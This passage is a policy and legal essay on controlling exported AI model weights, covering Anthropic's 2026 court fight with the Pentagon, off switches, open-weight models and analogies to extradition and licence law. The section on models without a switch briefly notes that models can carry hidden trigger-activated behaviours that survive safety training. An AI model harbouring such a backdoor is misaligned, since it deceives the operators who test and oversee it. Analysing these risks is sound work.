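Practical access may be a bigger problem than error rates. Nikolić and colleagues designed their test to work by asking the model questions, without access to its weights. That suits cases where a company is suspected of selling a renamed copy of Llama as a chatbot, because anyone can ask the chatbot questions, but the public can't do the same with a navy's targeting system.

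### What Anthropic could know about Minab

Even a perfect test of a model's origin wouldn't show what anyone had done with the model. This problem arose after a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026, the first day of US operations there. Amnesty International reported more than 150 dead, including at least 120 children. The US military's use of Anthropic's model Claude was already public knowledge. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Claude was one of the AI tools in Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that generates targets, ranks them and helps match weapons to them.

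In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he didn't know exactly how Claude had been used in the strike. But he also said the use hadn't violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

The Next Web finds these statements hard to reconcile. Amodei may have relied on general knowledge of Maven, which might require a person to approve every strike. But that requirement means little if the person approves whatever appears on the screen. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, warned that human decisions could become a "rubber stamp" as targeting speeds up.

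US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. We can't infer from that average how carefully anyone checked the school, because many people presumably worked at the same time and planners may have chosen some targets long before. If the answer was recorded anywhere, it would be in the military's records.

Amodei's uncertainty is consistent with what Anthropic had told a federal appeals court in April. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's position that once the Pentagon has deployed its models, it has no visibility into them and no "kill switch" for them. Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026) adds that the company said it couldn't manipulate Claude on classified military networks. Anthropic was supplying its own country's government, and a foreign defence ministry would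 probably not have given it more visibility.

Even senators with power over the Pentagon's budget had trouble getting answers. Amnesty International USA reported in June that the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a bill limiting the defence secretary's travel funds until he released the investigation into the strike. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that the Pentagon still hadn't published its findings by late November.

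### Why recipients resist a foreign off switch

The biggest objection to technical control is that governments won't accept a foreign off switch in a system they depend on. An air-defence system that might stop working because of a political argument with the supplier's country is dangerous to own, even if the supplier never uses the switch. Berger expects security agencies to avoid private suppliers, especially foreign ones, if cut-offs like Microsoft's become common.

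Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how sensitive governments are about suppliers' technical control. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then labelled it a supply-chain risk, a designation that the Associated Press describes as protection against sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic argued in its defence that it did not control deployed models. An appeals court upheld the label by two votes to one in September 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A California court had ruled for Anthropic in a parallel case.

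If the United States regards possible interference by an American company as a security risk, other countries will probably worry more about a deliberate off switch under American control. They also have to worry about the American government, because the Commerce Department's letter in June led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer.

Recipients can often get a model from another source. The Pentagon cancelled a $200 million contract with Anthropic, and OpenAI agreed to supply its technology instead. A foreign ministry can download an open-weight model that has no off switch. Technical control, like a licence, therefore gives a supplier real power only while its model is much better than the unrestricted ones.

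Longer permissions would make the recipient less afraid of the switch, but they would also make it less useful to the supplier. US forces struck a reported 13,000 targets in Iran in less than six weeks. A ninety-day permission issued on the eve of the war would have remained valid throughout those strikes. The parties could instead let a neutral body issue the renewals, or require two of three countries to agree before a permission lapses. The recipient would then have less to fear from one hostile government, but the supplier could no longer stop a breach by itself.

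A model that follows a treaty should be easier to accept because it has no switch for a foreign government to use. But if the model refuses a commander's order during a battle, knowing that his own government signed the treaty may not reassure him.

The objection is much weaker for civilian recipients. A shipping company can operate for a few days without its route planner, and it probably depends on foreign software already. It might well accept attested hardware in exchange for a better model. In that case, it couldn't have given the navy a working copy, and the navy would have had to ask the supplier for one or settle for a model that anyone can download.

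## The view that recipient states should decide how a model is used

People who take this view think the state that receives a model should decide how to use it, and that a supplier's restrictions may even put the country at risk. The navy's government might resent having to ask a foreign company for permission. Defending the country is the government's job, and its own law already limits how it may do so. Voters can remove the government if it does badly, but they can't remove the company's directors or the government of the company's home country.

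Suppose a town buys a fire engine from a manufacturer who disapproves of gambling, and the contract bans firefighters from using it at casinos. If a casino burns down, residents can vote out the councillors who signed the contract, but they have no vote on the manufacturer. The town would be worse off if the manufacturer could extend the ban to pubs next year, or remotely stop the engine on its way to a fire.

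The biggest court fight over this view so far was domestic. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fought Anthropic in two courts over limits on the use of Claude. The department was a military customer objecting to a supplier's terms, as a foreign defence ministry might, although the dispute involved no exported weights.

### Why a state might refuse a supplier's limits

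Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, set out the Pentagon's position in a January 2026 speech that ruled out AI with "ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications", as Hendrix (2026) reports in *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*. The argument depends on the word "lawful", because Congress, the courts and the military's own lawyers already decide what American forces may do. A supplier's extra limits therefore add one company's preferences to rules made by public institutions. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, who wrote that control of military operations belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

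An army also needs to know that its equipment will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to the uncertainty a vendor creates by keeping control over lawful military uses of AI that a mission depends on. The uncertainty is greater with a foreign supplier, because its own government may pressure it.

Vague terms make this worse. If a contract bans "mass surveillance", somebody has to decide whether that covers reading the public posts of everyone who works at a port. If the supplier decides, it can read the term narrowly for a government it likes and broadly for one it dislikes. Even an honest supplier might change its interpretation under a new chief executive.

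### The two uses Anthropic excluded

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed history of the dispute. The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Its terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets on its own. These limits didn't initially worry the Pentagon, which gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

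In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept two. OpenAI, Google and xAI all accepted the Pentagon's condition, according to KIOS's *Hegseth threatens to blacklist Anthropic over 'woke AI' concerns* (2026).

Anthropic excluded the use of Claude to run lethal weapons alone because it thought the model wasn't reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. It argued for the surveillance exclusion on the grounds that AI makes things possible that lawmakers hadn't anticipated, so a promise to stay within the law would protect Americans less than it appeared to.

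Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worried that with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. This directly answers the argument that a democratic state should decide how it uses a model, because soldiers who refuse illegal orders are one of the checks on an elected government, and autonomous weapons could remove that check.

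Anthropic denied that it wanted to run military operations. Amodei wrote that decisions about them belong to the Pentagon, not private companies, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, complained in a four-page memo that Anthropic wanted to restrict the military beyond what the law required and to have a say in operational decisions. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December to call them in real time if it needed an exception. A commander under missile attack could reasonably object to waiting for the company to answer a call.

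Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that media reports identified the operation as the January capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader. The executive made the remark to a software vendor, and the court record doesn't show what the executive was worried about. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it.

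On February 24 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950s law, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile because they treated Claude as both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

Anthropic refused, and on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal designation on March 3, relying on two statutes.

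### The California ruling

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On August 27 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for the company on nearly all its claims.

By then the government had dropped its main technical argument, that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a war. Nobody disputed the company's position that it couldn't see or control deployed models, so the two exclusions were only contract terms. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

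The remaining claim was that the Pentagon couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because the company had criticised it in the press. Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the statute in her case, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", didn't cover Anthropic.

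The government's behaviour weakened its case. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Agencies later worked with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its AI suppliers, so her ruling doesn't affect the core of the sovereignty argument. A state can still refuse to buy a restricted model, but under this ruling the US government can't use a law against saboteurs to punish the company that offered it.

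A week later, Michael announced that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The designation under the other statute remained in force.

### The appeals court's majority and dissent

On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld that designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The case concerned a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. The law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it.

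The judges disagreed mainly about whether manipulation requires bad intent. Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, decided that it doesn't. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the definition he used, "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, which counts as manipulation under this definition. Katsas didn't doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought they were irrelevant.

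The two disputed limits were in a contract, so the majority also had to connect them to training. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic was able and willing to enforce its contract through training, and that the Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude would "fail to engage", a phrase quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

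The court pointed out that Claude had already refused some government requests. In one incident the government cited repeatedly, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident shows that a model's training can hinder government users, but it is weak evidence that a missile defence system would fail.

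The majority's concern about future models is more persuasive. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer in May that AI would be totally different in three months. A military that relies on Claude will want the next version, and Anthropic will decide how to train it.

According to Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign*, Anthropic called Hegseth's new argument a retreat, telling the court that he had abandoned his claim about an "operational veto" over deployed models. He now feared that Anthropic would secretly build limits into a future model and that the Pentagon's tests would miss them. The Pentagon and cloud providers test each new Claude model before operational use, but tests can't cover every situation that might arise in a war.

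Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer also argued the Pentagon had a gentler option, which was not to buy the model. The majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* adds that the judges were sceptical about harm to Anthropic's reputation, since the company's reported valuation had passed $900 billion.

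Karen Henderson, dissenting, read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it, sabotage and malicious interference, and concluded that Congress meant deceptive and subversive acts. A sign that bans "knives, guns and other objects" from a courtroom doesn't ban umbrellas, and by similar reasoning the law doesn't cover a company that openly states what its product won't do.

Henderson also warned that any contractor that can enforce a limit the Pentagon considers unreasonable would have to give in or risk being labelled a threat to national security. The National Law Review article makes a similar point about a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay.

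Both readings have drawbacks. The majority's gives the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" little effect. Under Henderson's, the Pentagon couldn't use this law against an open limit, even one that could stop a weapon as effectively as a secret one. But an open limit gives the Pentagon the chance to find out in time to decide against buying the weapon.

The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible, because the California statute requires an "adversary" and the other covers "any person". Their findings about speech are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, while the majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

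On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It complained that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Frazier (2026) agrees in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress had different threats in mind.

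The government opposed the rehearing request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that such requests rarely succeed but thinks this one has a better chance than most. The ban on using Claude in Pentagon work stands until the court acts.

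### Macron and the American switch

The US government argued for unrestricted use when it was the customer. Mondaq describes its policy as seeking unfettered access to AI for its own purposes while curtailing access abroad, and reports that its June letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

French president Emmanuel Macron raised the problem that month at a G7 summit lunch with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to National Law Review, he warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would hurt both the economies that build on American AI and the American companies that sell it.

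Macron's complaint about sudden withdrawal differs from Hegseth's complaint about Anthropic's terms. A French company that had agreed never to use Fable 5 for surveillance would have lost the model in June along with everyone else, and dropping every use restriction wouldn't have helped the company.

A binding American promise to keep supplying models already in use would help more, but it would have to bind future presidents and allow exceptions for real emergencies. The Commerce Department thought it faced such an emergency in June, so a promise with a broad emergency clause might not have prevented the shutdown. Allies could also ask for notice, such as ninety days before any cut-off, which would at least give a hospital or ministry time to move its work to another model.

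### Models without a switch

A state can avoid both use limits and switches by downloading a model released under a permissive licence. In mid-June, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence. US government evaluators judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and comparable overall to an American model about six months older. A defence ministry might well accept a model that is six months behind if nobody can withdraw it.

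Many users have already moved to Chinese models. National Law Review puts the models' share at roughly 61% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different models. This reflects developers' demand for cheap, capable models more than governments' worry about the letter.

Governments had already started seeking AI free from foreign control. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) cites an index that counted nearly 130 such national projects in more than 50 countries by January 2026. But many of these projects rely on foreign models. The United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore's SEA-LION also moved to a Qwen base.

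A permissive licence doesn't remove the supplier's influence over how the model behaves. Kurosaki notes that a model can carry a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger and survives standard safety training. If the Pentagon worries about what Anthropic might put into Claude, a ministry that downloads a Chinese model has at least as much reason to worry. The ministry can retrain and test the model for as long as it likes, but it can't be sure that it has found every hidden behaviour.

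The downloaded copy also becomes outdated. Z.ai has no duty to publish its next model on the same terms, and a ministry that depends on free releases has no contract to enforce if they stop.

### Conditions that buyers already accept

States often accept conditions on equipment they buy from abroad. A state that buys American fighter jets normally promises to use them only for agreed purposes, such as self-defence, and not to pass them on without American consent. Buyers of reactors commonly promise to use them peacefully and accept international inspections. These states are still sovereign, because they chose to accept the conditions in return for the equipment.

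This is a good reply to the claim that use restrictions insult a state's sovereignty. But it works better for restrictions set by supplying states than for those set by companies, because governments usually negotiate these conditions and have to answer for them at home, whereas Anthropic wrote its usage policy itself. Jet buyers also have few alternatives, while anyone can download GLM-5.2.

Suppliers can also decline to sell. The commentator thezvi argues in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk* that the Pentagon treated a company's ordinary freedom to choose its contracts as an attempt to seize power. Even Thayer, who supports the designation, accepts that a company may decline the government's business. Hegseth went further by threatening to use the Defense Production Act, which would have taken that choice away.

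Anthropic's refusal didn't give it much of a veto either, because three of its leading competitors had accepted the Pentagon's terms. The accusation would be fairer if every capable supplier refused together.

The argument from voters also leaves out many of the people a military model could harm, since people in another country can't vote against the navy that targets their port. Some recipient governments don't face meaningful elections, and a recipient that promises only to follow its own law can usually change that law. "All lawful uses" is therefore a much weaker promise from some governments than from others.

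### Limits that can change after delivery

The town in the earlier example can plan around a casino ban it knows about before buying the fire engine, either by keeping an old engine for casinos or by choosing another manufacturer. It can't plan around a remote control, because it doesn't know when or why the manufacturer will use it.

The Pentagon objected both to fixed limits on use and to changes after delivery. It demanded that Claude be available for all lawful uses, rejecting even Anthropic's disclosed ban on two uses. Michael warned in a memo that the company might disable or alter Claude during a war, but the government later dropped that claim.

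Recipients of exported weights have a good argument against limits that can change, such as permissions that lapse, policies that the supplier can rewrite on its website, and exceptions that require asking the supplier. Each would let a foreign company, or a government pressuring it, affect a military operation already under way.

Fixed limits are easier to defend. The weights on a recipient's machines don't change unless somebody changes them, so the recipient can test the model's refusals before relying on the model. A short, precise list of forbidden uses also leaves the supplier little room for political interpretation. A country that gives up autonomous weapons in peacetime may want them after an invasion, but states take the same risk when they sign an arms treaty, and they can negotiate a right to withdraw.

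The limits a recipient can most easily accept are also the hardest for the supplier to enforce. The supplier's main threat would again be to withhold the next version, which works only on a navy that needs newer versions. Katsas worried about this kind of dependence.

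## Who may complain: extradition law and third-party rights

Someone needs the right to object when a recipient ignores the limits on a supplied model, whoever set them. States have had a similar problem in extradition for well over a century. Once a state hands over a suspect for trial on particular charges, the receiving state controls the prisoner, the prosecutors and the court. Under the rule of specialty, it may try the suspect only for the offences for which they were extradited.

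Extradition treaties don't cover software, so they bear on model weights only by analogy. But American judges have disagreed for decades about who may complain when a government goes beyond the terms on which a person was surrendered, and people harmed by a misused model would face much the same dispute.

### The sailor and the treaty of 1842

William Rauscher was second mate on an American ship. After a crew member died, Britain extradited Rauscher to the United States for murder under an 1842 treaty between the two countries. American prosecutors then tried him for inflicting cruel and unusual punishment on the man, and the jury convicted him. The treaty didn't list that crime as extraditable.

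In *United States v. Rauscher* (1886), the Supreme Court held that the trial court had no power to try Rauscher for an offense other than the one for which he had been extradited. The treaty did not expressly state this rule, known as specialty, but the Court found it in the treaty's "manifest scope and object", as Bernacchi (1992) recounts in *Standing for the Doctrine of Specialty in Extradition Treaties*. The treaty's list of serious crimes would have little point if a government could request a man for murder and then try him for any other crime. The Court also relied on acts of Congress that protected surrendered people during their trials.

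Rauscher could rely on the extradition treaty himself, whether or not Britain protested, because the US Constitution makes treaties law that judges must apply.

Modern treaties usually state the rule explicitly. *International Extradition, the Principle of Specialty, and Effective Treaty Enforcement* (Levitt, 1992) quotes the treaty between the United States and Israel, which forbids detaining, trying or punishing a surrendered person for any offence other than the one for which they were extradited. The protection ends if the surrendering state consents, or if the person is free to leave and stays for another 60 days. It does not cover crimes committed after the extradition.

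### Whether the prisoner may object

Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether other defendants can do what Rauscher did. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, lets them. In *United States v. Najohn* (1986), it allowed a man extradited from Switzerland to raise any objection that Switzerland could have raised. His objection failed because Switzerland had already agreed to the new charges. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, took a similar position in *United States v. Puentes* (1995).

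The Second Circuit, in New York, requires the surrendering state to protest before a defendant can complain. Colombia extradited Yesid Rios Suarez, a drug trafficker, after the United States assured it that he wouldn't get a life sentence. The judge sentenced him to 648 months (54 years). In *United States v. Suarez* (2015), the appeals court held that he couldn't complain of any breach of the assurance because Colombia hadn't officially objected.

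Other courts have treated the right as belonging to the surrendering state alone. In a 1989 decision Bernacchi cites, the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, said that only the nations that signed a treaty may raise a violation of it. The Sixth Circuit said in 1985 that the right to insist on specialty belongs to the surrendering state. If that state's government has not objected, a defendant's own objection therefore fails in New York and Texas, but a court in California will consider it.

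The argument for leaving the matter to states is that the rule exists for their benefit. One court called it "a privilege of the asylum state, designed to protect its dignity and interests". If that state's government is content with the extra charges, its dignity has not been harmed, and it would be odd for a judge to dismiss them on its behalf.

Bernacchi replies that the rule also protects the extradited person, and that Rauscher's case settled the point. Levitt argues, more practically, that even if only states can have rights under international law, letting individuals enforce what the states agreed is the best way to ensure enforcement. Levitt seems right, because a government with many other dealings with the United States may not want a quarrel over one prisoner, while the prisoner has a strong reason to object.

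European Union law is more favourable to the surrendered person. In 2008, the EU's Court of Justice described specialty as giving that person a right not to face prosecution for other offences.

The case of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, shows how much a state can achieve by objecting. The Bahamas extradited him in December 2022 on fraud and related charges. Over the next three months, American prosecutors added five more charges, including bank fraud and bribery of Chinese officials. Bankman-Fried objected that the Bahamas hadn't agreed to them, and the prosecutors said they would ask for its consent.

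He then went to court in the Bahamas, where a judge barred the government from consenting until he'd had a chance to argue against it. The American prosecutors moved the five charges to a separate trial. In New York, Judge Lewis Kaplan refused to dismiss the case. But in July 2023 the Bahamas told the United States that it had never meant to extradite him on one of the original charges, which concerned illegal campaign donations. Prosecutors dropped that charge the same day.

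A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven other charges that November, and prosecutors later abandoned the second trial, partly because the Bahamas still hadn't consented. The court that helped him most was in the surrendering state, where it could control what its own government agreed to. His benefit was limited, because prosecutors still used the donations at trial as evidence of the fraud.

### Specialty for model weights

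Suppose two countries wrote a similar rule for model weights. The supplying state would approve a model for planning shipping routes, and the recipient state would promise to allow no other use. If the shipping company then gave its copy to the navy, as in the earlier example, the supplying state could object that the recipient state had exceeded the terms of supply.

The approved use would play the role that the offence plays in an extradition order. Courts would still have to decide how different a new use must be before it breaks the rule. American courts have asked whether the surrendering state would regard the new charge as separate from the one it approved. The European ruling of 2008 concerned two men surrendered to Finland as suspected amphetamine smugglers. Finnish prosecutors charged them with importing hashish instead, and the Court of Justice held that a change of drug didn't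 by itself create a different offence. On that reasoning, a company approved to route container ships could probably route ferries too. Choosing ships to attack is clearly a different use, but whether planning a voyage for landing craft is also different would be open to dispute.

Consent works like a waiver. Switzerland could approve new charges against Najohn, and a supplying state could likewise approve a military use it had originally forbidden. In the United States, even the courts that let a prisoner object accept that the surrendering state can waive the objection. A supplying state could also waive the complaint of someone harmed by a supplied model if that person's right to complain came only from that state. Meta's exception for American defence agencies was a similar waiver.

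The rule also forbids the receiving state to send the prisoner on to a third country without permission. The equivalent for weights would be a ban on retransfer, but it would have to cover transfers within a country too. Re-extradition means crossing another border, while the shipping company and the navy are in the same country. The American export rules deal with this better because they cover changes of user inside one foreign country.

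Leaked weights are like a defendant who was brought to trial without being extradited. The Supreme Court decided such a case, Frederick Ker's, on the same day as Rauscher's. A private agent had kidnapped Ker in Peru and brought him to face trial in Illinois. Ker had no protection under the extradition treaty because nobody had used it. The Court took the same approach in 1992 to Humberto Álvarez Machain, a Mexican doctor whose kidnapping the US government had arranged, even though Mexico protested. If courts treated weights the same way, someone who stole a model would be freer to use it than someone who bought it. A supplying state would therefore want the treaty to cover the model however the recipient state got it.

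Courts have disagreed about whether specialty applies when a state hands over a prisoner willingly but outside any treaty. Levitt cites a 1972 ruling from New York that it does. In *United States v. Valencia-Trujillo* (2009), the Eleventh Circuit held that Joaquín Valencia-Trujillo couldn't invoke the rule because Colombia had extradited him under its own law and no treaty governed his surrender. A government that lets its developers publish weights for anyone to download looks more like Colombia in that case than like Britain in Rauscher's, because it has allowed the model to leave without getting a promise from any particular country.

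The biggest difference is that a model can be copied and a prisoner cannot. If the receiving state breaks its promise, a court can dismiss the extra charge or let the prisoner go home, but neither remedy works on a model that the navy may have copied ten times.

A prisoner can also object. Rauscher was in court with a lawyer and knew what the charge was. The extradition rule protects the person being handed over, whereas a supplier of model weights hands over a file, and the people who need protection may be on a ship in another country's port. They won't know that the navy has the model, and they may learn of the breach only if they survive a missile strike.

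Some American courts require a protest from the surrendering government, but the prisoner can usually tell that government what has happened. No one could do this for a supplied model, except perhaps an employee of the navy or the shipping company. A rule that only the supplying state may complain would therefore be considerably weaker for weights than the equivalent rule is for extradited people.

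Specialty is also easier to enforce because a forbidden prosecution can't go far without coming before a judge, who has the power to stop it. Use restrictions on model weights lack this check, since a naval officer can ask a model for a list of targets without going to court.

States also have reason to respect specialty because most of them both request and surrender suspects. If a government breaches it, other countries may refuse its next request. Only a few countries supply leading AI models, so most recipients have no similar favour to withhold. A supplier's nearest substitute is to refuse to send the next model.

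### Limits on shared evidence

Evidence shared between states is a closer match to exported weights than extradited prisoners are. Under mutual legal assistance treaties, one state collects bank records, emails or witness statements for another state's prosecutors. This evidence can be copied as easily as weights can, and people who have read it still know its contents after returning it. The person with the most to lose is often someone other than the bank that supplied the records or the police who asked for them.

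The treaties commonly limit how the receiving state may use evidence. A 1994 treaty between the United States and Britain forbids using evidence for purposes not stated in the request, unless the state that provided it consents first. A 1973 treaty between the United States and Switzerland goes further and covers investigations as well as trials. If Switzerland sends bank records for a fraud case, American investigators can't simply use them to look for an unrelated offence.

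This would be a good starting point for an agreement on model weights. The recipient would state its purpose before delivery and ask again before using the weights for anything else. The limit would apply to the contents of the file, so it would cover any copy the navy used.

Under a 2003 agreement between the United States and the European Union, a state may use evidence for any purpose once it has become public in the proceedings for which it was sent. This is sensible for evidence, since there is little point in stopping prosecutors from using information that is already public. A supplying state should be wary of copying the rule for weights, because if a leak ended the restriction, a recipient that wanted to escape it would have a reason to be careless.

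Defendants have less room to complain under evidence treaties than under extradition law. The American treaty with Britain expressly gives private people no right to have evidence excluded. A defendant who thinks prosecutors have misused bank records from London has to rely on the British government to object.

Misuse is also hard to detect outside a courtroom. An investigator who reads about an unrelated crime in a bank record can look for other evidence of it and never mention the record. Misuse can be similarly hard to prove in extradition. Levitt describes the case of Joel Davis, whom Israel extradited for mail fraud, arson and conspiracy to murder a tax official. The judge who sentenced him had read a memorandum that also mentioned tax fraud, which wasn't in the extradition order. Davis argued that this had affected his sentence. The appeals court never decided the point because he had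 raised it too late, and it would have been hard to establish what had influenced the judge anyway. A navy's use of a model would normally leave even less public evidence.

### The television and its source code

A private contract can give outsiders a right to complain without any treaty. A California lawsuit about a television concerns whether an ordinary software licence already does so.

Software Freedom Conservancy, an American non-profit that campaigns for free software, bought a Vizio smart TV in 2018. The TV ran Linux and other programs licensed under the GNU General Public License (GPL). This licence lets companies use and sell the software, but those that sell it in a product must provide the source code or a written offer to supply it. The Conservancy asked for the code, thought Vizio's answers were inadequate, and sued in 2021, as Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source*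 explains.

Software Freedom Conservancy sued Vizio as a customer. It argued that the programmers who wrote the software had made their contract with Vizio partly for the benefit of anyone who bought the television. It asked for the code but no money.

Vizio first argued that copyright law preempted the claim, a defence that also threatens many restrictions on AI models. The Orange County Superior Court rejected this argument in December 2023 in *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2023). The court explained that federal law displaces a contract claim that merely repeats a copyright owner's control over copying or distribution, but allows a claim based on an additional promise. A promise to hand over source code is additional because copyright doesn't oblige anyone to reveal anything. Earlier in the case, a federal court had called the right to receive the code "the very opposite"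 of copyright's exclusive rights.

An outsider who sued over a model would face the same test, so a ban on using it to choose targets would be a safer basis for the suit than a ban on passing on the weights.

The Orange County Superior Court's *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2024) applied California's three-part test for third-party beneficiaries the following March. Under that test, the outsider must actually benefit from the contract, providing that benefit must have been a motivating purpose of the contracting parties, and letting the outsider sue must fit the contract's objectives and what the parties could reasonably expect.

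Vizio accepted that the Conservancy met the first two requirements but disputed the last. In Vizio's favour, the Free Software Foundation, which wrote the GPL, had stated online that only copyright holders could enforce it, and the Conservancy's own Bradley Kuhn had said much the same in 2012. The Conservancy replied that these comments weren't in the licence, which promises source code to "any third party", and that nobody could assume everyone who accepted the licence had read them. The court decided that the matter needed a trial.

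The Conservancy's strongest argument is that buyers need a right to sue because copyright holders have little incentive to do it for them. DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024) describes this reasoning in the 2023 order. AI developers also have little incentive to sue, and none had taken a user to court over its terms when Henderson and Lemley looked.

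The Conservancy also had a simpler argument that didn't depend on the law on third parties. Vizio's televisions display an offer to supply source code on request, and a Conservancy employee, Paul Visscher, had made such a request, which might create a direct contract between the Conservancy and Vizio. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* reports that Judge Sandy Leal at first leaned towards this view, and against the third-party argument, mainly on procedural grounds. But the final ruling in February 2026 sent both arguments to a jury. According to Baker Botts, the two sides still disagreed about who had made the request and when.

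Vizio won a narrower point in December 2025. The Conservancy's claim had seemed to require that buyers be able to change the software and put it back on a working television. The Orange County Superior Court's *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2025) held that the GPL's second version imposes no such duty, and the court refused to imply one because the drafters could easily have included it. A judge may likewise decline to fill gaps in a model's use restrictions. For example, a ban on "choosing military targets" might not cover a system that ranks targets a person has already chosen.

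The court set the trial for August 10 to 19, 2026, as Washington (2026) reported in *A TV Open-Source Trial Could Shape Whether Car Owners Can Demand Dashboard*. No verdict was publicly known by early December. Software Freedom Conservancy's case page still listed the lawsuit as ongoing and the trial date as "late 2026", but the page's last marked update was in February.

A win for the Conservancy would help people who are owed something under a licence, such as a copy of the code, more than people trying to enforce a ban on military use. The GPL mentions third parties and promises them something specific, and the Conservancy owned one of the televisions. In a typical use policy for an AI model, the user makes promises only to the developer. A court could easily conclude that the developer was protecting its reputation and that any benefit to people the navy might harm was incidental.

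### Naming the people who may sue

A supplier can avoid most of this uncertainty by naming the beneficiaries in the contract. The contract with the shipping company could state that the supplying state and anyone injured by a forbidden military use may enforce the ban. This would largely settle the question that the Vizio case left for a jury, because the company would struggle to argue that it did not expect a lawsuit its own contract allows.

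English law is even more permissive. Under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, a third party can enforce a term if the contract expressly says so. The contract can identify the third party by name or as a member of a class, and that person need not have existed when it was signed. A contract that gives this right to "any person injured by a use that clause 4 forbids" could therefore cover someone born ten years after the weights were delivered.

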